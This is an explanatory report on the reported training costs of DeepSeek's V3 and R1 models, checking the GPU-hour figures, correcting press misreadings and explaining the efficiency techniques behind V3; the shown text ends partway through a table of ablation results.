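# DeepSeek's Low Reported Training Costs and Whether Frontier AI Depends on Ever-Larger Capital

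## What did DeepSeek release, and what can the cost of a model mean?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company in Hangzhou that develops large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most people outside the field first heard of it in January 2025. It had just released two models that came close to the best American ones on many tests, and it reported that the computing for the final training of one of them cost under $6 million. Shares in chip makers fell sharply in response. The leading American laboratories were by then spending billions of dollars a year. This set off a debate about whether progress in frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, depends on ever-larger capital.

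### A hedge fund's laboratory

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had studied AI at Zhejiang University and kept buying computing equipment well beyond what trading required. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) describes two machines. The first, Firefly I, had 1,100 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI) and cost about 200 million yuan. Firefly II followed two years later, with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and cost 1 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million. Liang began buying those chips in 2021, before the United States limited exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to Fortune (2025), acquaintances thought the purchases were an odd hobby, and one business partner admitted that nobody had taken Liang's plan for a 10,000-chip cluster seriously.

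In the spring of 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would pursue human-level AI through a separate organisation, and it incorporated DeepSeek that July. Venture capital was hard to get. Liang told Yu that investors wanted to be able to sell their stakes quickly, which did not suit a company that put research first, so High-Flyer funded DeepSeek from its own research budget. DeepSeek also started with a large stock of chips that had already been paid for. In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the real constraint was the American restrictions on chips.

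### V3 and R1

DeepSeek (2024) announced its V3 language model on 26 December 2024. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. V3 has 671 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. On the tests in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it trailed both on factual questions in English.

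On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) released R1, a reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers and can check and revise its work as it goes. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had announced in September 2024. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) agreed in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, that R1 matched o1 in reasoning. But they thought the published comparison flattered R1, because DeepSeek had left out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead.

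Both models have open weights: DeepSeek published the parameters, and anyone can download, run or modify them. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and V3 under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but, as The Decoder noted, ruled out military applications. By September 2025, users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face had downloaded R1 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Open weights are of limited use in the dispute over cost, because outsiders could test the models' capabilities and see their size but could not work out from the parameters how many experiments DeepSeek had run beforehand or what it had paid for its chips.

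### How a laboratory makes a language model

The work has two stages. In the first, pretraining, engineers feed the network an enormous body of text and have it predict each next token. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are random too. After each batch of text, a program measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces the base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

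Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

R1 is known mainly for its use of reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from V3's base model and at first skipped the fine-tuning step. They gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic with answers that a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt's score was compared with the group's average (dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation). Training then made the model more likely to produce the above-average attempts and less likely to produce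 the below-average ones. Over 10,400 rounds, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This experimental model, R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1 itself, the team went back to the base model and used fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 more examples, and a last round of reinforcement learning. Because R1 builds on V3's pretraining, any cost given for R1's own training is in addition to V3's.

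Almost all of the expense of such a run is computing. Practitioners estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For V3 that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip that DeepSeek used, Nvidia's H800, has a theoretical peak of just under 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. One chip running constantly at that speed would need more than a century. Laboratories therefore run thousands of chips in parallel for weeks, and the bill is mostly for the use of those chips. Electricity and maintenance add little, as Liang told Yu that they came to about 1% of the hardware's cost each year.

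Pretraining usually takes the largest share of training compute. It accounted for 96% of V3's GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour), while post-training took less than 0.2%. Reinforcement learning can use far more than that, because the model has to generate every attempt before it can be scored, and some attempts are tens of thousands of tokens long.

Computing also dominates the budgets of whole companies. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, it made up about 70% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, compared with 57% for the Chinese developer MiniMax in the first nine months of that year and 62% for Z.ai, also Chinese, in the first half. The Anthropic figure is less certain because it relies on press reports of the company's projections, while the other two come from stock-market filings.

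### Three prices for one model

A model's stated cost may refer to any of three quantities. The final-run cost is the price of the computing used in the training run that produced the released model. The development cost adds the experiments, failed runs, data and staff that made the run possible. The capital outlay is what a company spends on chips, servers and data centres, which serve many models and users.

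Outsiders can often estimate the final-run cost, because it follows from a few quantities:

final-run cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining on H800s. Halving the utilisation or doubling the rent doubles the cost of a run.

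A hypothetical laboratory shows how much the three prices can differ. It owns 10,000 chips, for which it paid $400 million including servers, networking and a building. It trains its new model on 1,000 of those chips for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. At a market rent of $2 per GPU hour, the final run's one million GPU hours cost $2 million. Before that run, its researchers had used nine million GPU hours, worth $18 million at the same rent, on small trials, abandoned designs and one large run that failed. Salaries and data cost another $20 million, bringing the total to $40 million. The laboratory can truthfully say that its model cost $2 million, that it cost $40 million, or that making it took a $400 million facility.

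The three figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The $40 million includes the $2 million, and the hourly rent already includes part of the chips' purchase price. A rival that knows the training recipe and can rent chips could repeat the run for about $2 million, but one that has to find the recipe faces something like $40 million. The $400 million is what it costs to operate at this scale. The final run used only about 1% of the hours that the chips can supply in a year, which leaves capacity for the next model and for paying users.

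The example's one-to-ten ratio of final run to total computing is realistic. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, and that the final runs of its released models accounted for 9.6% of it. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The margins of error are wide and the estimates leave out salaries, but at all three companies, most of the computing spending went to work other than the final runs of released models. Liang described the same gap in 2023, before DeepSeek had published any model. Liang told Yu that copying takes only a few training attempts with the help of public papers and code, whereas research needs much more computing because it involves all kinds of experiments and comparisons.

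### Two claims about money and progress

DeepSeek's low figure became famous because it seemed relevant to a larger dispute. One side makes the capital claim, that each generation of frontier models needs much more capital than the last. Capability has risen with the amount of computing, computing costs money, and AI developers have not earned enough to pay for it from revenue. In Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were more than twice its revenue, MiniMax's were about six times, and Z.ai's were more than eleven times. Investors covered the difference. If they refuse to keep paying, or if revenue falls short of expectations, the growth in computing stops and progress slows.

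Spending on computing has grown a great deal since DeepSeek's releases. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 showed plans to spend up to $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

The opposing position, the efficiency claim, is that better methods can advance the frontier without such growth in spending. V3 looked like evidence for it within hours of its release. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta had used about 11 times as many GPU hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model, as V3 needed, and concluded that a laboratory could now train a 2024 frontier-class model for less than $6 million. Liang also gave the claim some support in the 2024 interview, saying that "more investments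 do not equal more innovation" and that large firms would otherwise have monopolised innovation already. But Liang also called researchers' appetite for computing endless, and DeepSeek cared how many chips it could get.

Both sides accept that training methods improve. Researchers measure the improvement as algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a method yields per unit of computing, and multiply it by the physical computing used to get effective compute. If a laboratory's chips stay the same and its methods become twice as efficient, its effective compute doubles. The two sides disagree about how fast the frontier would move if physical computing stopped growing and only the methods improved. A defender of the capital claim can argue that finding better methods itself takes large experiments. Patel and colleagues cite the argument of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that more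 capable models are worth so much that developers put any savings into larger ones, so efficiency raises spending.

The two claims lead to different forecasts for AI. Under the capital claim, funding limits how fast AI can advance. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing budget would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029 if it tripled each year from its 2026 level, while all companies' combined capital expenditure on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The leading laboratories have been able to grow faster than the industry as a whole because they still use only part of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI expects that room to shrink within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how fast the world can build chips and data centres, and gains in capability could slow. Under the efficiency claim, budgets would be a poor guide to progress. Capabilities could keep rising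 even if AI investment collapsed, and the next leading model might come from a laboratory with too little money to have attracted forecasters' attention.

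## Where do the $5.6 million and $294,000 figures come from?

Both figures are estimates of final-run costs, not amounts from DeepSeek's accounts. DeepSeek calculated them by multiplying the GPU hours used in training by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The $5.576 million is for V3, and the $294,000 is for the extra training that turned V3's base model into R1.

### V3's 2.788 million GPU hours

The cost table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* has three stages.

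| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Context extension is a further round of training that lets a model handle longer passages of text. DeepSeek extended its model's context in two steps, first to about 32,000 tokens and then to about 128,000.

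DeepSeek's pretraining figure of 2,664,000 GPU hours exactly equals its reported training speed multiplied by the amount of training data. DeepSeek reported that its cluster of 2,048 H800s took 3.7 days, or 180,000 GPU hours, to process a trillion tokens, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion. At that speed, pretraining took about 54 days. Because the match is exact, DeepSeek probably calculated the total from the speed instead of adding up the hours its machines logged, so the total may omit time lost to broken chips and restarts. DeepSeek did report that it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model and train again from there, which would have added hours.

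Right after giving the total, DeepSeek warned that it covered only V3's "official training" and excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (Ablation experiments remove or change one part of a model to see how much it contributes.) So the company never offered $5.576 million as V3's development cost. Many readers missed the warning. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an early commentary, argued that it was deceptive to price a model by its final run. Its author later added a note acknowledging that DeepSeek had said the costs were incomplete.

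### Are the hours plausible?

Outsiders can test the hours by working out how fast each chip must have run. The rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token puts V3's pretraining at about 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and dividing that by the reported time gives the speed:

- Time: 2,664,000 hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.59 × 10⁹ GPU seconds
- Speed: 3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.43 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip

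The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. It has slower network connections but, as Patel and colleagues note, the same computing power. Its peak in 16-bit arithmetic is therefore the same as the H100's, about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which means V3's utilisation was about 35%.

If DeepSeek had reported far too few hours, the implied utilisation would be implausibly high, such as 80%. Even at 100% utilisation, the run would have needed about 920,000 GPU hours with 16-bit arithmetic, so a lower figure would have been impossible. The reported hours imply 35%, which is within the 15 to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining on H800s, but at the top of it. At 15%, pretraining would have taken 6.1 million GPU hours and cost $12.3 million, a little more than twice what DeepSeek reported.

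Measuring against the 16-bit peak gives a generous figure, because V3 did most of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format that the chip can process twice as fast. Against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was about 17%. Epoch AI ran the same check soon after R1's release and got 23% because it assumed a slower variant of the H800, though DeepSeek's description of how it linked the chips within each server suggests it used the faster one. Epoch AI called its result "unspectacular" and thought the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much.

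Epoch AI attributed DeepSeek's modest utilisation to network traffic. In a mixture of experts, the sub-networks that a token needs are mostly on other chips, so the cluster has to send data between chips constantly. Epoch AI estimated that delivering tokens to their experts for the prediction step alone would take more than 11 days over the cluster's slower links. Adding the return traffic and the correction step could bring the total to more than the roughly 55 days that the whole run lasted. DeepSeek needed engineering workarounds to reach even the utilisation it did.

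DeepSeek later published direct measurements in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which reported that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million GPU hours, almost exactly the original figure. The paper gives each chip's speed as 385 trillion FLOP per second, or 39% of the 16-bit peak. The 343 trillion calculated above is lower because the rule of thumb gives 222 billion FLOP per token, while Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion. The rule leaves out part of the work of attention, the operation in which the model compares each token with those before it. With 250 billion FLOP per token, the calculation also gives 385 trillion.

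These numbers are consistent with one another, but they all come from DeepSeek, and Liang co-wrote the later paper. A company trying to mislead could also have published consistent figures.

William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, tried to predict the cost from general formulas. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, arrived at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU hours, and called the agreement with DeepSeek's figures remarkably good. The agreement is partly luck, because two of Press's choices roughly cancel out. Press counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total compared with the calculation above, where they count as two. Press also raises the total by assuming that most of the training used passages of about 32,000 tokens, a length that DeepSeek reached only in the context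 extension.

### What if the chips cost more than $2 an hour?

The total rises and falls in proportion to the rent. Each extra ten cents an hour adds about $279,000 to V3's cost.

Press puts the cost of a chip at $10,000 a year, mostly for the purchase, or $1.14 an hour. At that rate, V3's final run would cost $3.2 million. Press says full operating costs may add another 50 to 100%. That would raise the rate to between $1.71 and $2.28 an hour, a range that includes DeepSeek's assumption, and the cost of the run to between $4.8 million and $6.4 million.

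According to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the cloud company RunPod charged $2.49 or $2.69 an hour for an H100 in April 2026, depending on the version. At those prices, V3's GPU hours would cost $6.9 million to $7.5 million, somewhat more than the reported $5.6 million. These are on-demand rates, which require no commitment, and a company renting 2,048 chips for two months could expect a discount.

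No realistic rental price for the chips would change the order of magnitude of the cost of V3's final run. Each chip would have to rent for about $36 an hour for the run to cost $100 million.

### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 when it released the model in January 2025. Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 had taken about $1 million of computing. The official figure came in September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its supplement lists the costs, and the updated preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* includes the breakdown, again at $2 an hour.

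| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Each of the two large entries is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. DeepSeek trained the experimental R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, which gives 101,376 GPU-hours. It trained R1 itself on the same number of chips for what it called "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours". Four full days would be 96 hours, which would add about $16,000. R1-Zero's cost belongs in the total even though R1 did not inherit its parameters, because some of R1's early training examples were cleaned-up R1-Zero answers.

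The table has a line for creating the fine-tuning data but no separate line for the fine-tuning itself. If DeepSeek left that cost out, the omission is tiny. The main fine-tuning set had about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. Three passes through it at V3's pretraining speed would take about 2,300 GPU hours, which would cost less than $5,000.

R1-Zero's hours are harder to check than V3's, because in reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time generating answers, which uses little of their arithmetic capacity. But they can be roughly checked from the number of answers R1-Zero produced, which was 512 for each of its 10,400 training steps, or 5.3 million in all. Suppose the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, well above the 4,000 or so that Epoch AI read from DeepSeek's charts for the first 8,000 steps. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports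 that an H800 in DeepSeek's own service generates 1,850 tokens a second. At that speed, all the answers would take about 8,000 GPU hours, less than a tenth of what DeepSeek reported.

Waiting for the longest answers could explain much of the difference. The model generated answers in rounds of 8,192, enough for 16 training steps. DeepSeek capped each answer at 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. According to Epoch AI, R1 produced about 50 tokens a second for an individual user. At that speed, an answer at the cap would take about 11 minutes at first and 22 minutes later. If every round included an answer that long and the next round had to wait for it, generation would take about 143 of the 198 hours, leaving the rest for scoring answers and updating the parameters. This estimate depends on guesses about how DeepSeek organised the run, but it doesn't suggest that 198 hours was too short.

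The same details show why Epoch AI's estimate was about three times too high. DeepSeek had not yet disclosed how many answers it used per step, so Epoch AI used the settings from an earlier DeepSeek project, which implied 65,536 answers instead of the actual 512. Epoch AI also assumed that the chips would be as busy as in pretraining, which lowered the estimate and offset much of that error.

R1's $294,000 comes on top of the cost of the base model. Pretraining and context extension for V3 cost $5.566 million, so the final-run cost of R1 from start to finish was about $5.86 million, of which 5% was specific to R1.

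### How the press misread the figures

In January 2025, V3's figure was the only one in circulation, and commentators applied it to R1. The investor Gavin Baker objected in Fortune (2025) that the $6 million figure for R1 was badly misleading because it excluded DeepSeek's earlier research. But that exclusion came from V3's report, so Baker was also treating the two models as one. Epoch AI complained that public discussion kept confusing V3's pretraining with R1's reinforcement learning.

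The $6 million figure turned out to be nearly right for R1's final training run, because reinforcement learning added so little to the cost. Many people mistook it for the cost of developing R1.

After the Nature paper came out, the press made the opposite mistake. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* reported that training the model had taken "$294,000 and 512 Nvidia H800 chips". Those figures leave out the base model, which was trained on 2,048 chips and accounted for about 95% of the final-run cost.

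A Reuters story carried by CTV News reported the $294,000 alongside a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. Training a foundation model includes pretraining, so the right figure to compare is R1's $5.86 million, which includes the base model. OpenAI spent at least 340 times as much as DeepSeek using the $294,000 figure, but at least 17 times as much using the $5.86 million figure. The story also mentioned only the 80 hours of R1's own training, so a reader who multiplied those hours by 512 chips and $2 per chip-hour would get $82,000 instead of $294,000.

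ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech’s massive* compared the $294,000 with a 2024 forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that building a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion. Amodei was talking about the whole cost of a future frontier model, while the $294,000 covered only the last stages of training an existing one. The body of Scientific American's article correctly added about $6 million for the base model, but its subheading gave the cost of making the model as $300,000.

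### What can outsiders confirm?

V3's published weights and configuration file establish the model's size, so anyone can check the 37 billion active parameters in the FLOP calculation. Epoch AI calculated from the configuration file that 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are in routed experts, subnetworks that each process only some tokens. The file also shows that only 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer process any given token.

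Outsiders can also test the training speed. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the settings for benchmark runs of V3's architecture on H100s with DeepSeek's communication software. A laboratory with enough H100s could time a short run and compare the result with DeepSeek's figure of 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, allowing for the H100's faster connections.

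The token count is DeepSeek's own claim and cannot be checked from the weights, which do not show how much text the model was trained on. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text at the same speed, pretraining would have cost $10.7 million. But the reported 14.8 trillion tokens is close to the 13.4 trillion that Press gets by applying a common rule, 20 training tokens per parameter, to a model with 671 billion parameters. Epoch AI also found the reported count in line with other models of V3's size.

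Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting its costs, though some sceptics thought V3 was too good to have been trained with the computing DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI acknowledged that Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much computing and performed significantly worse, but attributed the difference to V3's better design.

Readers also have to trust DeepSeek about which chips it used. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s after the United States banned their export to China, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The dispute matters a great deal for export controls but much less for the cost estimate, because the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed, although H100s might have finished the run somewhat sooner.

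The GPU hours reported for R1 have the least outside support. Peer review improved the paper's technical detail, but Scientific American's account does not mention anyone inspecting DeepSeek's computing records. Even if R1's stages had taken three times as many hours as DeepSeek reported, the final-run cost of R1, including its base model, would rise only from $5.86 million to about $6.4 million.

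## How did DeepSeek train V3 with so little computing?

DeepSeek did it mainly by designing a model that does far less arithmetic for each token. V3 has more parameters than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model before it, but uses only a small share of them for each token. DeepSeek also switched to 8-bit arithmetic and found a new way to schedule work across chips, which kept this unusual design from running slowly.

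### V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the sizes of Llama 3.1 405B and its training data, and Meta lists the GPU hours in the model's documentation.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| Pretraining FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 11.5 |
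| GPU hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.79 million (H800) | 11.1 |

DeepSeek's savings in GPU hours and in operations were nearly proportional, so it did not run its chips much harder than Meta did. Dividing operations by hours gives about 342 trillion FLOP per second for each of Meta's chips and 343 trillion for each of DeepSeek's, where DeepSeek's figure counts only the 2.664 million GPU hours spent on pretraining V3. Meta's average probably includes time lost to faults, since the run stopped 466 times in one 54-day stretch. While running, Meta's chips reached 380 to 430 trillion, compared with the 385 trillion that Zhao and colleagues later reported for V3. The amount of training text differs by only 5%, so almost all of the saving comes from V3 using fewer parameters for each token.

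The comparison is only fair if the two models are about equally capable. In DeepSeek's own tests of the base models, reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 leads in mathematics (61.6 against 49.0 on the MATH test) and programming (65.2 against 54.9 on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems). The two are level on trivia, and Llama is ahead on reading comprehension. Llama is also very slightly better at predicting ordinary text, the task models are directly trained on in pretraining.

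Llama 3.1 405B was a strong model when it came out in July 2024. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page ranks it second of the 67 models tracked at the time. But it was not efficient. Meta chose a standard dense design, in which every token uses every parameter, to keep training stable. It credited the model's improvement over Llama 2 mostly to better data and more computing.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which is also dense, is a tougher comparison for V3. With 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, it needed about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of Llama's total. In DeepSeek's tests it still beat Llama on MATH and, narrowly, on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, though it scored much lower on trivia questions. V3 outscored Qwen on most tests with less than half the computing, which is a real gain in efficiency but much smaller than the elevenfold difference in computing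 between V3 and Llama.

### Only a few experts per token

Each of V3's 61 layers has an attention step, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. Feed-forward networks hold most of a large model's parameters. From the fourth layer on, DeepSeek replaced the single large feed-forward network with 257 small ones, called experts. One shared expert processes every token, while each token goes to only eight of the 256 routed experts.

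By this point in the network a token is a list of 7,168 numbers. A small component called the router handles it in four steps:

1. It compares the token's numbers with a learned list for each routed expert, which gives every expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight process the token, and the layer takes a weighted average of their outputs, with higher-scoring experts counting for more.
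4. The layer adds the shared expert's output and the token's original numbers.

V3 has 37 billion active parameters per token. About 20 billion of them are in the routed experts, which have 653 billion parameters in total, because each token uses only eight of every 256 routed experts. The rest come from the model's other 18 billion parameters, nearly all of which are active for every token.

The model can leave so many of its parameters idle because different kinds of text require different knowledge. When DeepSeek ran code, mathematics and other kinds of text through small trial models, different experts were heavily used for each kind.

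Earlier mixtures of experts generally used larger experts. DeepSeek's fine-grained design uses smaller ones, which gives the router many more combinations to choose from. If V3 had 32 experts, each eight times as large, and sent each token to one, the arithmetic per token would be the same but the router would have only 32 options. V3 instead sends each token to eight of 256 routed experts, which allows about 400 trillion combinations. The shared expert is meant to learn what all text has in common, such as basic grammar, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it.

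The design reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, so the cluster still has to store all 671 billion parameters and move tokens between the chips that hold them. Press, whose general formulas came close to V3's reported hours, concluded that V3 follows the same scaling laws as other models, which relate a model's size to the computing needed to train it.

### Keeping the experts equally busy

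A router can easily send most tokens to a few experts. The chips holding those experts then fall behind while others sit idle, and the experts that receive few tokens learn little. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the error that training is meant to reduce. But a large penalty makes the model worse, because training then sacrifices some accuracy for balance.

DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when picking the top eight. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of each underused one by the same amount. Suppose two experts score 0.60 and 0.58 for a token, and only one of the eight places is left. If the first has been overloaded and the second underused for 15 steps, their adjusted scores are 0.585 and 0.595, and the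 token goes to the second. The bias affects only which experts are picked, and the weights in the average still come from the original scores.

DeepSeek also kept a tiny penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage. Some other systems skip tokens when an expert is full, but DeepSeek reported that the load stayed balanced enough that V3 never had to.

### Arithmetic in 8 bits

Most laboratories trained with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 values. The number of operations stays the same, but NVIDIA rates the H100 as twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, and 8-bit numbers also use less memory and network capacity.

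The difficulty with 8-bit numbers is rounding. Software normally scales a whole table of numbers so that the largest just fits the 8-bit range, so a single unusually large value can push all the others towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that an extreme value distorts only its own group. It used groups of 128 for the values passing through the network and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

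The chips introduced another error, because an H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. In a trial with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was almost 2%. DeepSeek's engineers fixed this by moving the running total into a 32-bit format after every 128 products.

DeepSeek also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision. Partly for this reason, as Interconnects noted, using 8-bit numbers speeds up training by less than the factor of two that the chip's peak speeds suggest.

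### Moving data while computing

DeepSeek spread each layer's routed experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to travel to their experts and back. The connections between chips in the same server carried 160 gigabytes a second, but those between servers carried only 50. Without optimization, communication would have taken about as long as computation.

The American export rules explain only part of this problem. They slowed the links inside each server to less than half the H100's effective speed, by Epoch AI's estimate. But the links between servers in Meta's clusters also ran at 50 gigabytes a second. Meta was training a dense model, which doesn't need to send tokens to experts on other machines.

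DeepSeek first reduced the traffic between servers by limiting each token to experts on at most four of them. The token crosses the slow network once for each server, and the faster links inside the server then carry it to the right chips.

A scheduling method called DualPipe lets chips keep computing during most of the remaining traffic. DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages on different chips and split each batch of text into small pieces that pass through the stages in turn. Each piece goes forward to produce predictions and then backward to work out corrections to the model. DualPipe pairs a piece going forward with another going backward, so that a chip can compute for one while the network moves the other's data.

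DualPipe also sends pieces of each training batch in from both ends of the chain, which shortens the wait at the start and end of each training step. With 16 stages, a standard schedule leaves every chip idle for the time it takes to run 15 forward and backward passes. DualPipe leaves seven gaps, each shorter than one forward and backward pass. In exchange, the cluster has to store two copies of the parameters, and 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip handle communication instead of arithmetic.

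This engineering got roughly the same share of peak speed out of V3's chips as Meta got out of its own. V3 reached 35 to 39% of the 16-bit peak, depending on how one counts operations, but needed the faster 8-bit format to do so, while Meta reached 38 to 43% with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Without the engineering, a mixture of experts would have lost much of its computing savings to idle chips.

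### Predicting two tokens at once

In ordinary pretraining, the model predicts one token at each position. V3 also predicts the token after that, using a small extra module of one layer. Errors in this second prediction count 0.3 times as much as errors in the first for the initial 10 trillion tokens of training, and 0.1 times as much afterwards. The second prediction gives the model more to learn from in each passage of text, and DeepSeek suggests that it may also encourage the model to plan ahead.

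Operators can remove the module after training or use it to generate text faster. If they keep it, the module predicts the second token and the main model checks the prediction. DeepSeek found that 85 to 90% of the predictions were right, which made generation 1.8 times as fast.

### Latent attention mainly saves on serving

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V2 earlier in 2024, affects the cost of running V3 more than the cost of training it. To generate each new token, a model uses information from every earlier token. It stores this information as a set of numbers for each token in each layer, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In a long conversation, this cache can fill much of a chip's memory and limit how many users the chip can serve.

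Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and V3 has 128 in each layer. Storing everything they need would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores a compressed summary of 576 numbers, from which it can recover what each head needs. Llama 3.1 405B also stores less by having groups of heads share the same numbers, but it still keeps 2,048, and it has twice as many layers. At two bytes per number, a conversation of 128,000 tokens takes about 9 gigabytes in V3 and 66 in Llama. The H100s that Meta used have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

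The compression helps much less in training, because the model processes all the tokens in a passage together and doesn't need to keep a cache. It also adds arithmetic when the model is generating text. Epoch AI calculated that V3's attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once a conversation reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with around 50,000 for Llama 3 70B.

### How much did each choice help?

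DeepSeek tested two-token prediction and bias balancing by training pairs of models that differed only in whether they used the technique being tested. Each model in the larger pairs had about 229 billion parameters and was trained on a little over half a trillion tokens.

| Test | One token | Two tokens | Penalty balancing | Bias balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.5 | 66.6 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
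| HumanEval (programming) | 44.5 | 53.7 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.3 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 74.5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 38.6 | 39.8 | 37.2 | 39.6 |

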